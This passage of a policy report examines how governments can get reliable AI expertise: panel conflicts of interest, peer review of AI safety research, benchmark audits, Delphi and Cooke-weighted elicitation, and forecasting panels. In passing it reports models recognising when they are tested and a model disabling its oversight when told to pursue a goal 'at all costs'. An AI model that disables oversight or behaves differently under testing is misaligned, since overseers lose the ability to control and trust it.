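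Recusal deals with that problem more directly. Under a recusal rule, Barral could work on AI in healthcare but would leave the discussion when it turned to Google's models. The panel would lose her knowledge only on those subjects, though they may be the ones she knows best. There are so few frontier developers that an employee of one might have to miss much of the work on frontier AI. The UN panel has 40 members, so it could manage with such absences, and Tucker and colleagues want it to have recusal rules and a standing committee to apply them.

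Recusal would be more awkward when the EU panel votes on an alert, because not voting has the same effect as voting against. If ten members withdrew because their organisations worked with the developer, the alert would still need 31 votes from the remaining 50. The Commission could fix this by leaving recused members out of the total.

Zenner would accept members with industry ties as long as enough of their colleagues have none and the panel is impartial overall. This keeps the most expertise on the panel, and it is close to what the UN has done, since seven company employees can't outvote the 33 other members. But on a technical question that only a handful of members understand, two or three company researchers might be most of the people whose opinion counts.

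Mixed funding can reduce donors' influence but doesn't address conflicts of interest from members' jobs. Tucker and colleagues propose that the UN panel draw on a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular report. This would directly exclude little expertise, but donors who can't choose what they pay for may give less, leaving the panel with fewer staff to find and check studies. If the pool included foundations with stakes in AI companies, the conflict that Byline Times reported would also remain. The UN could exclude such donors or limit each one's share. In the meantime, it could publish the amounts and conditions of its existing donations without having to give up any experts or money.

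## Is AI safety research peer reviewed, and does that matter?

Even an independent expert panel can only weigh the research that exists. Much of AI safety research becomes public without formal peer review. Peer review is also a weaker filter than many officials probably assume, so they need to know how a finding was checked and what errors those checks could have caught.

### How findings become public

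The table below draws partly on *An alignment journal features and policies*, in which the organisers of a new journal criticise the existing ways of publishing alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). The organisers have an interest in finding fault with other venues, but their complaints are specific.

| Route | Who checks the work first | Main weakness |
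|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Outside reviewers chosen by an editor | Slow, and reviewers may not know the alignment literature |
| Conference paper | Usually at least three reviewers, then a more senior researcher | Rushed reviewers from a limited pool |
| Workshop paper | Reviewers who apply a lower bar | Lets weak papers through |
| Preprint | Nobody, beyond basic screening by the server | Only a few popular papers get deep scrutiny |
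| Company report or system card | The company's staff, sometimes with outside testers | The company decides what to test and publish |
| Forum post | Nobody, though readers comment and vote | Feedback depends on who happens to read it |

The same study often appears in several places. A team may post a preprint, summarise it on a forum and present it at a conference months later. An official who reads the preprint is relying on unreviewed work that may later pass or fail review.

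### New venues for alignment research

Alignment researchers have started to build their own venues. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) describes a first issue of nine papers from a 2024 conference and a second issue tied to a conference in August 2025. People from the same network are now launching the Alignment Journal. According to *The alignment journal organization personnel and scope*, the journal began with eight senior editors and invited papers, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, though it is unclear whether it did.

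The journal plans to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 each. One of them will also write a public "reviewer abstract" of a few paragraphs on the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. This would give an official who can't follow 40 pages of proofs an expert's opinion of what the paper establishes. But readers are least likely to see the harshest reviews. Authors who dislike the abstract and can't get it changed may withdraw the paper. If the journal rejects a paper, the discussion stays confidential unless the authors release it, although reviewers may post their own comments.

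Much of the evidence that governments use will fall outside the journal's scope. Its editors want claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. They will reject without review any paper that presents a benchmark or tests what a model can do or tends to do, unless it also makes a theoretical or conceptual advance. They welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier systems, but would probably turn away a paper that only measures whether this year's models can copy themselves to a new server. For now, they are also unlikely to consider papers on AI governance.

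Company ties are also an issue. One senior editor leads a team at Google DeepMind, and one of the journal's advisers works on safety at OpenAI. A commenter on *An alignment journal coming soon* asked what would happen if AI companies offered to fund the journal. The reply suggested disclosure on every paper with an author from the company, and rules to keep editors and reviewers unbiased.

### How much of the evidence is unreviewed?

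The references in the loss of control section of the 2026 International AI Safety Report give some idea of how much AI safety research is peer reviewed. Bengio and colleagues number their references in order of first appearance, and 64 of them, numbers 690 to 753, first appear in this section. The table sorts these by where the reference list says they were published. Journal articles and full conference papers count as peer reviewed. Workshop papers, book chapters and reports from governments or think tanks count as "other", because the checking they get varies a lot.

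| Type of reference | 690–714: history and debate | 715–753: model behaviour and remedies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviewed | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Preprint | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Company document | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Other | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| All | 25 | 39 | 64 |

Peer-reviewed work makes up 39% of the references, and preprints and company documents make up 45%. Preprints alone make up 41%, almost the same share that Tran and colleagues found in public comments on proposed AI rules.

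About half of the section's references on the history of the idea and the debate over its seriousness are peer reviewed, including a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The share is lower, at a third, for references on what models do and what might restrain them. The section cites two system cards and three preprints for its claim that leading models can often recognise when they are being tested.

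This count is rough. Some of the preprints may have passed review since, and a few of the journal articles are essays that editors may have accepted without outside reviewers. It also leaves out 17 references that the section uses but that first appear earlier in the report. Nine of those have the asterisk that marks industry work, so including them would raise the companies' share. The asterisk seems to be missing from two works that Anthropic's researchers published themselves.

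Dozens of outsiders commented on drafts of the report, which offers some protection against errors. But the report summarizes research, and reviewers usually can't tell from a summary whether an underlying experiment was badly run.

### How reliable is conference review?

Peer reviewing all those preprints would have helped less than one might expect. The best evidence comes from two experiments at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

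In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, the programme chairs of the NeurIPS conference, ran its first experiment on the consistency of peer review. They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

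In 2021, after submissions had grown more than fivefold, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time without the reviewers' knowledge. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023), so growth had not made the decisions noticeably less consistent.

The two committees disagreed on only 23% of papers, but mostly because each rejected more than three-quarters of them. They accepted 22.7% on average, and if they had accepted that share at random, they would have disagreed on 35% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. They agreed even less about which papers deserved special attention. One committee picked 29 for prominent presentations and the other picked 25, with only three in common. They flagged 23 and 22 papers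 for ethical review, again with three in common, which is discouraging if conference reviewers are expected to spot research that could do harm.

Much of the inconsistency seems to come from differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as *y = f + b + e*, where *f* is the part of a paper's quality that all reviewers recognise, *b* is how generous or harsh the reviewer tends to be, and *e* is the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they removed *b*, the variances of *f* and *e* were almost identical, at 1.28 and 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation in scores reflected views that other reviewers didn't share.

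Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers after seven years. Among accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result suggests that officials should treat acceptance as a sign that a paper is probably not terrible, and should not assume that a rejected paper is wrong.

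Governments mostly need to know whether reviewers catch errors. Neither experiment measured this directly, but the 2021 results provide a little indirect evidence. In four cases, one committee accepted a paper that the organisers then rejected for what they considered a fatal flaw. In two others, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Most of the 203 disagreements were therefore probably about merit, such as novelty, rather than correctness. The results don't show how often both committees missed a flaw.

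### Reviews written by AI

Both experiments took place before chatbots could write a plausible review in a minute. The workload has also grown since then. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading conference, received 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews for its 2026 meeting, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*.

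Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University became suspicious when reviews of his papers were unusually wordy and asked for non-standard statistical analyses. He offered a reward to anyone who could scan the conference's submissions for AI-generated text. Pangram, which sells a detection tool, took up the offer and classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. More than half of the reviews showed some use of AI. Papers received nearly four reviews each, so if the fully AI-generated reviews had been assigned at random, about 60% of papers would have received at least one. AI-generated text was less common in the papers. Pangram classified 199 papers, about 1%, as fully AI-generated and found that AI had written more than half the text of another 9%, according to TechStory.

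Pangram has a commercial interest in finding AI text, but when it tested its tool on reviews from 2022, the tool labeled none of them fully AI-generated. This is good evidence that the tool rarely confuses ordinary human writing with a chatbot's, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish a review that a chatbot wrote from one that a person drafted and a chatbot rewrote.

ICLR's organisers responded by warning that they may reject a reviewer's own papers without review if the reviewer submits false claims or invented references, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. Punishing these errors rather than all AI use seems sensible, because AI can also improve a review. The Alignment Journal intends to let reviewers use language models freely, and may give them a report from a specialised AI service that costs $30 to $50 per paper. The bigger danger is that an editor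 will count four reviews as four independent opinions when two of them came from the same model.

### What two benchmark audits found

Some errors are discovered only after publication. Two audits in 2026 found serious faults in benchmarks that people had used for some time to measure AI progress.

One of them, FrontierMath, is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Some errors could instead raise scores, because a badly worded problem may be easier than its author intended. But on balance the earlier scores probably made the best models look weaker than they were.

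In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software bugs, and tests check whether the fixes work. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

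Faulty tests lower a model's score, while memorised answers raise it. If a model scored 80%, an official might have concluded that it still failed at one programming job in five, when faulty tests could have caused most of those failures. But if the model had memorised some of the answers, it might do worse on unfamiliar software than its score suggested. Faulty tests could also lead an official to think that progress had stalled, because further improvement hardly shows once the best models approach the highest score that an honest attempt can reach.

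For safety, underestimating a model's capabilities is usually more dangerous than overestimating them, because developers and regulators add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability. A policymaker who relied on the old FrontierMath scores would probably have underestimated the models. The direction of the error is less certain for SWE-bench Verified and could differ from model to model.

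Neither audit was fully independent. Epoch AI was correcting its own benchmark, and OpenAI had an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures. However, the problems are public, so outsiders can check OpenAI's claim, and Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September. Ordinary peer review would probably have missed most of these errors, since a reviewer with several papers to read won't work through hundreds of problems.

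### Is formal review worth the wait?

Formal review has advantages over waiting for comments online. An editor makes sure that a few qualified people read the whole paper, even if its subject is unfashionable, and the authors get detailed criticism they might not otherwise get. Review also removes some of the weakest work, which helps officials who can't judge an experiment on their own.

Peer review can be slow, but it doesn't have to delay publication. In 2021 NeurIPS took four months from the submission deadline to the decision, and authors whose papers are rejected often have to start again elsewhere. By then a developer may have replaced the model they studied. The Alignment Journal requires authors to post a preprint before they submit, so an official can read the work immediately and see later whether it passed review.

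Confidential evidence is a harder problem. METR learned important things about Anthropic's sabotage report from unpublished passages and private answers, which conference reviewers can't get. If governments accepted only peer-reviewed evidence, they would know very little about the models companies now use internally, though they would know a fair amount about last year's.

Formal review is therefore most useful for claims that should hold for years, such as whether a method of overseeing AI systems can work in principle. It is much less useful for claims about a single new model, so governments need other ways to check those.

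### Other ways to check a finding

Replication is the most convincing check because another team repeats the experiment to see whether it gets the same result. A government institute can replicate a company's safety test if the company gives it access to the same model. But this takes skilled staff, and the company may already have changed or withdrawn the model. Replication also can't settle what a result means. If a model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disables its oversight again when the test is repeated, researchers still don't know what it would do without that instruction.

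Publishing the data takes little effort and lets strangers find mistakes that nobody thought to look for. But developers can then train on public test questions, such as those in SWE-bench Verified, even by accident. Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath private to avoid this, so few outsiders can spot its errors. Benchmark owners could publish old questions once they have replaced them, but researchers can't do the same with data that would help someone make a biological weapon.

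A government could also commission a rapid review. It would choose the reviewers, pay them, set a deadline and, if necessary, have them sign confidentiality agreements. This needn't cost much. The Alignment Journal's organisers think it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, when a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At that price, reviewing all 29 preprints and company documents in the table would cost $87,000.

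Paying reviewers doesn't remove every obstacle. Many government scientists, including most of those at the UK's AI Security Institute, can't accept such payments. The organisers tried paying reviewers about $850 per paper for the 2025 conference proceedings. The first reports came promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond in the discussion that followed. Someone also has to choose papers for review quickly. In April, the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, was considering a faster track for AI governance, according to its *Team Discussion* (2026). It was also still discussing whether to evaluate a forum post from the previous October on the limits of reinforcement learning.

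Named public reviews let readers consider who the reviewer is and give reviewers some credit for careful work. But a junior researcher may go easy on a company that might later offer her a job. The Alignment Journal plans to keep reviewers anonymous to authors during the discussion and normally name them if it accepts the paper. That should protect frank discussion better than full openness, though reviewers will know from the start that their names are likely to be published.

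Commissioned and named reviews would work well together for the International AI Safety Report. Its secretariat could pick the dozen or so unreviewed studies most important to its conclusions, pay two or three specialists to review each, and print their signed assessments with the references. At the Alignment Journal's price, this would cost about $36,000.

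## How can disagreement among experts be turned into usable advice?

Experts who accept the same studies can still disagree about what will happen next. An official who hears from one specialist that a danger is remote and from another that it is pressing still has to decide what to do. There are three main ways of combining such views. Experts can negotiate a text, as the UN panel does. Organisers can hold a consensus conference, where participants look for points that most of them support. Or they can use structured expert elicitation, asking each expert for numerical estimates and combining them.

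| | Negotiated text | Consensus conference | Structured elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials get | Findings in agreed wording | A list of widely supported points | Probabilities or ratings |
| Who settles the result | The members or a chair | The writers, after comments | A formula |
| What happens to disagreement | Softer wording or a noted dissent | Disputed items tend to drop out | It appears as a spread, if the organisers publish it |
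| Main weakness | Readers can't tell how many experts agree | Contested choices stay open | Answers depend heavily on how the organisers word the question |

### What did the Singapore conferences agree on?

Singapore hosted a conference on priorities for AI safety research in April 2025 and a second on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the result of the second, which had more than 100 participants from 13 countries. They included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Staff from government AI safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea also took part, but the list of contributors includes nobody from CAISI, the American counterpart of those institutes.

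The writers started from the 2025 text and updated it with proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities. They sent the draft to all the participants and to a 14-member steering committee that included Bengio and Xue Lan, and revised it several times after written comments and in-person discussion. They aimed to keep points of "broad consensus", but they report no vote or threshold, so in practice an item got in if the writers judged that it had enough support.

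The 2025 edition divided research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition added a fourth, on helping society withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

Competitors can agree on such a list because they lose little by sharing much of their safety research. Casper and Mindermann compare this to Boeing and Airbus sharing aviation safety information. But policy research was outside the conference's scope, and the agreement doesn't settle the harder choices. For example, participants want better ways to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Both a company that publishes such models and someone who wants to ban them can support that research, but a minister still has to decide whether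 to allow new releases before it is finished.

On loss of control, too, the participants agree that limits are needed but not on where to put them, since they want researchers to define clear "red lines". They also list priorities under seven policy areas without ranking the areas, so a funder who can afford only two must still decide which ones.

Casper and Mindermann also write that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible "within months or years". An official can't tell from this whether most participants think such an attack is likely or merely conceivable. Somebody has to ask the participants for probabilities to find out.

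### How does a Delphi study work?

The Delphi method is the best-known way to turn expert disagreement into usable advice. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces it to a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer. Experts answer the same questions separately. The organiser then shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them, without names, and lets people revise. After two or three rounds, the organiser reports the final answers. Because nobody knows who wrote what, junior researchers don't have to defer to famous colleagues, who can also change their minds without embarrassment. The rounds also clear up disagreements caused only by people reading a question differently.

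*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the method with 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The study covered 24 risks, but experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

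For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments carried on as before, and once on the assumption that they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for four of the most severe risks:

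| Risk | Carrying on as before (95% confidence interval) | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Without new precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding these figures up, because the catastrophes would probably be correlated and they did not ask the experts for the chance of at least one occurring. They also described the precautions only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

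The numbers may be too high. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. Participants also rated the subjects they specialised in, and Saeri and colleagues point out that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records.

The study is probably more useful for showing where experts disagree. Experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as more than 60% of experts choosing the median (the middle answer) and at least 90% being within one point of it on a five-point scale. Experts reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable".

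Better evidence could settle disagreements about who is vulnerable, because these are mostly factual, but disagreements about who is responsible are mostly about values. If experts can't agree on whether a cloud computing company should answer for what its customers' AI agents do, another survey probably won't help, and a legislature should decide.

Some organisers deliberately look for disagreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a two-round "policy Delphi" with 29 European AI experts in mid-2024, and the first round identified the issues that divided them most. The experts were asked separately whether a policy was desirable and whether it was feasible. This helps a minister because two experts may oppose a global treaty for different reasons. One may think it is a bad idea, while the other thinks it is a good idea that China would never sign. Only the second might change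 their mind after a diplomatic breakthrough.

These exercises also share people. The chair and vice-chair of the EU's Scientific Panel co-wrote the Delphi study, as did Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus. Many of the study's co-authors also took part in it as experts. The warnings from these exercises are therefore not fully independent of each other, and the same is true of those from the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report.

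### How does Cooke's method weight experts?

Saeri and colleagues averaged their experts' answers without testing who was good at estimating probabilities. In 1991 Roger Cooke published a method, usually called the classical model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Calleo (2026) sets out the formulas in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

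The organiser knows the answers to the test questions and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values. She thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she judges her own uncertainty well, over many questions about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

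The organiser measures how far the results depart from this pattern:

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

Here *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in an interval, *p* is the expected share, and Σ sums over the four intervals. An empty interval adds zero. The calibration score, *C*, is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as *T*. This is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

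Take two experts who each answer ten questions:

| Interval | *p* | Expert A: true answers | A: *s* ln(*s*/*p*) | Expert B: true answers | B: *s* ln(*s*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 4 | 0.832 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 5 | 0.053 | 1 | −0.150 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.538 |
| Total | 1 | 10 | 0.075 | 10 | 1.057 |

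Multiplying the totals by 2*N*, which is 20, gives *T* = 1.50 for A and 21.13 for B. The calibration scores are about 0.68 for A and 0.0001 for B. Expert B expected one answer in ten to fall outside his outer values, and seven of the ten did. The chi-squared formula is only a rough approximation with so few questions. A direct calculation is even worse for B, as it puts the chance of a well-calibrated expert having seven or more answers outside at about nine in a million.

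Calibration isn't enough, because someone could score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The model therefore also rewards informativeness, *I*, which is the average over all the questions of

Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

where *r* is the share of the question's whole range that an interval takes up. The range runs from the lowest to the highest of all the experts' values and the true answer, plus 10% at each end.

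Suppose that, for one question, two experts estimate how many security flaws a model found last month, and the true answer is 50. Expert A gives the values 30, 60 and 110, and expert B gives 10, 15 and 20. Together their values run from 10 to 110, and extending that by 10 at each end gives a whole range of 0 to 120. A's values divide this range into four intervals that take up 25%, 25%, 42% and 8% of it, which gives an information score of 0.19. B's intervals take up 8%, 4%, 4% and 83%, which gives 1.98. B therefore scores about ten times as high as A on informativeness, even though the true answer is well above B's highest value.

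An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, or zero if *C* is below a cutoff. If these informativeness scores are typical of all ten questions, A gets 0.68 × 0.19 = 0.13 and B gets 0.0001 × 1.98 = 0.0002, or 99.85% and 0.15% of the total. With a cutoff of 0.05, for example, A gets all the weight. The organiser chooses the cutoff by trying different values and keeping the one that gives the experts' combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

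Such extreme weights depend on the assumption that the test questions are independent, which is often false. If five questions are about the price of oil in different months, one war could make an expert wrong on all five. Calleo found in simulations that such dependence could make the standard test reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts instead of the 5% it should reject. He estimated that the 18 to 21 test questions in each of three real social science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

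The correction can change the weights substantially. If our ten questions were equivalent to only five independent ones, *T* would halve for both experts. B's calibration score would rise to about 0.014 and, without a cutoff, his weight would increase from 0.15% to nearly 15%.

### What does the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect?

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the largest regular survey of forecasts about AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes a typical panel as having 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Members of the public also take part, as do about 60 superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

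The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to questions about AGI, given between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Under its demanding definition, a commercial system counts as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

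The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be a misleading summary. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. The range from 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is and leaves out disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, so the full spread is wider than those dates suggest.

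Some of the panel's short-term forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so this meant five correct answers. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

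*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found the same pattern elsewhere. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but the actual score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth.

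These misses happened largely because AI improved faster than the forecasters expected, so, as with the oil questions, they are closer to one big mistake than to several independent ones. They are a good reason to take the panel's earlier dates for AGI seriously. But they don't show how many years to subtract from 2050, because a system can do very well on benchmarks and still fall short in some of the occupations the definition covers.

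### Does skill on test questions carry over to AGI?

Choosing experts by their record is risky, because skill at predicting elections evidently doesn't guarantee skill at predicting technology. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Yet of the groups that Todd compared, superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent AI progress the most.

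Supporters of Cooke's model can reply that the organiser should choose test questions close to the subject. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) did this for an event with no precedent by testing its experts on past changes in food prices. Such a test can show who knows the food market and who is overconfident, but not who understands what happens when a country leaves a customs union. Questions about past AI benchmarks would have the same limitation if the subject were loss of control. Their answers would also share a common cause, so more relevant questions are likely to be less independent.

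The evidence for the model is also open to some doubt. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical institution scored better on technical questions than their students, which suggests that the scores do measure expertise. But when Cooke and a colleague compared their weights with a simple average, they used the same scoring formula and questions that had set the weights, which favours their method. A fairer comparison would set the weights on some questions and test them on others.

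However, equal weighting would give expert B as much influence as expert A, even though the correct answer fell outside B's 90% range on seven of ten questions. For AI, it is probably reasonable to use test questions to identify badly overconfident experts, but not to decide whether one competent expert deserves 30% of the weight and another 20%. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, 2020) notes that more questions help with both tasks.

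Officials can also consult several kinds of expert. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours concludes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that nobody can reliably predict when AGI will arrive, and that different groups of experts have different weaknesses.

### What does a median hide?

In Wave 2, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. But about a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or lower, and about a quarter put it at 81% or higher, so the median doesn't represent the view of either group.

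An average can be even more misleading. If half of a panel puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other half at 40%, the average is 21%, which is close to what Saeri and colleagues reported for dangerous capabilities. The average would also be 21% if everyone agreed on that figure. If the panel is split, the official should find out why. Saeri and colleagues say their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so their averages need to be read with this in mind.

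Panels can make disagreement usable by publishing the spread of their members' forecasts and the reasons behind them. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the middle half of individual forecasts on the chart. In June 2026 the LEAP panel considered the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that some members thought smaller disasters would first prompt governments to act. An official who learns this can ask whether the government could respond to a smaller disaster in time.

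Negotiated reports could also show how much experts disagree, with little extra work. For example, members of the International AI Safety Report's expert panel could anonymously give probabilities for the report's most disputed claims, and the report could print the distribution beside the text.

### Do precise numbers invite misuse?

Experts disagree partly because small changes in a question can produce very different numbers. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about the automation of every occupation, the year was 2098, so a lobbyist could honestly quote either date.

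Even the organisers of an expert panel can misread its results. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It then reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected its report after readers noticed the error.

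But vague words can be misused too, and that misuse is harder to catch. Readers could find the Institute's mistake because it had published both the question and the numbers. They can't run the same check on a claim that a risk is "serious". Organisers can make numbers harder to misuse by always printing the exact question, the date and the spread next to the headline figure. Officials should refuse to use a number that lacks these details.

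### How can a decision maker use a range?

One way is to work out how likely an event would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose experts put the chance of a $100 billion AI-enabled cyberattack in the next five years at anywhere from 4% to 30%. A defence programme that would halve the damage would save $50 billion if the attack came. If the programme costs $1 billion, it is worth buying when the chance is above 2%, so all the experts should support it. If it costs $10 billion, the chance has to be above 20%, so the decision depends on which experts are right. A minister could buy the programme now at the lower price, but at the higher price could first pay for research into the question that divides the experts.

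Ranges also help with timing. If a government needs ten years to pass laws and train inspectors for AGI, it could wait until 2040 if it planned around the panel's median of 2050. To be ready by 2039, the early date in the panel's range, it would have to start in 2029. Starting early wastes some money if AGI comes late, but starting late could leave the country with no inspectors when it needs them. The early date is better to plan around, especially since the panel's recent errors have mostly been forecasts that were too late.

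Officials can also use forecasts for different scenarios to decide what to watch. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. If AI progress is slow, the median LEAP expert expects them to reach $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If progress is rapid, the figures are $50 billion and $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in 2031. An agency could plan for $46 billion in 2031, draw up backup plans for $70 billion and $93 billion, and switch plans if losses in 2028 are near $50 billion.

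## Can expert advice keep up with the technology?

Expert panels describe AI as it was when they stopped gathering evidence. Officials read their findings weeks or months later and often keep using them until the next report comes out. How much this matters depends on how long the delays are and how quickly AI changes.

### How long are the delays?

The table's last column shows how much longer the tasks AI can complete would have become during each delay if their length doubled every four months.

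| Delay | Start | End | Days | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026: evidence cutoff to publication | 1 December 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 64 | × 1.4 |
| EU panel: call for applicants to appointment | 16 June 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 350 | × 7.3 |
| EU panel: appointment to first known contribution to enforcement | 1 June 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 158 | × 2.5 |
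| UN panel: appointment to Preliminary Report | 12 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 139 | × 2.2 |
| UN panel: disclosure of the Hugging Face attack to first brief | 16 July 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 67 | × 1.5 |

The EU panel's contribution was to suggest questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, 508 days after the call for applicants. Whether this counts as formal input is debatable.

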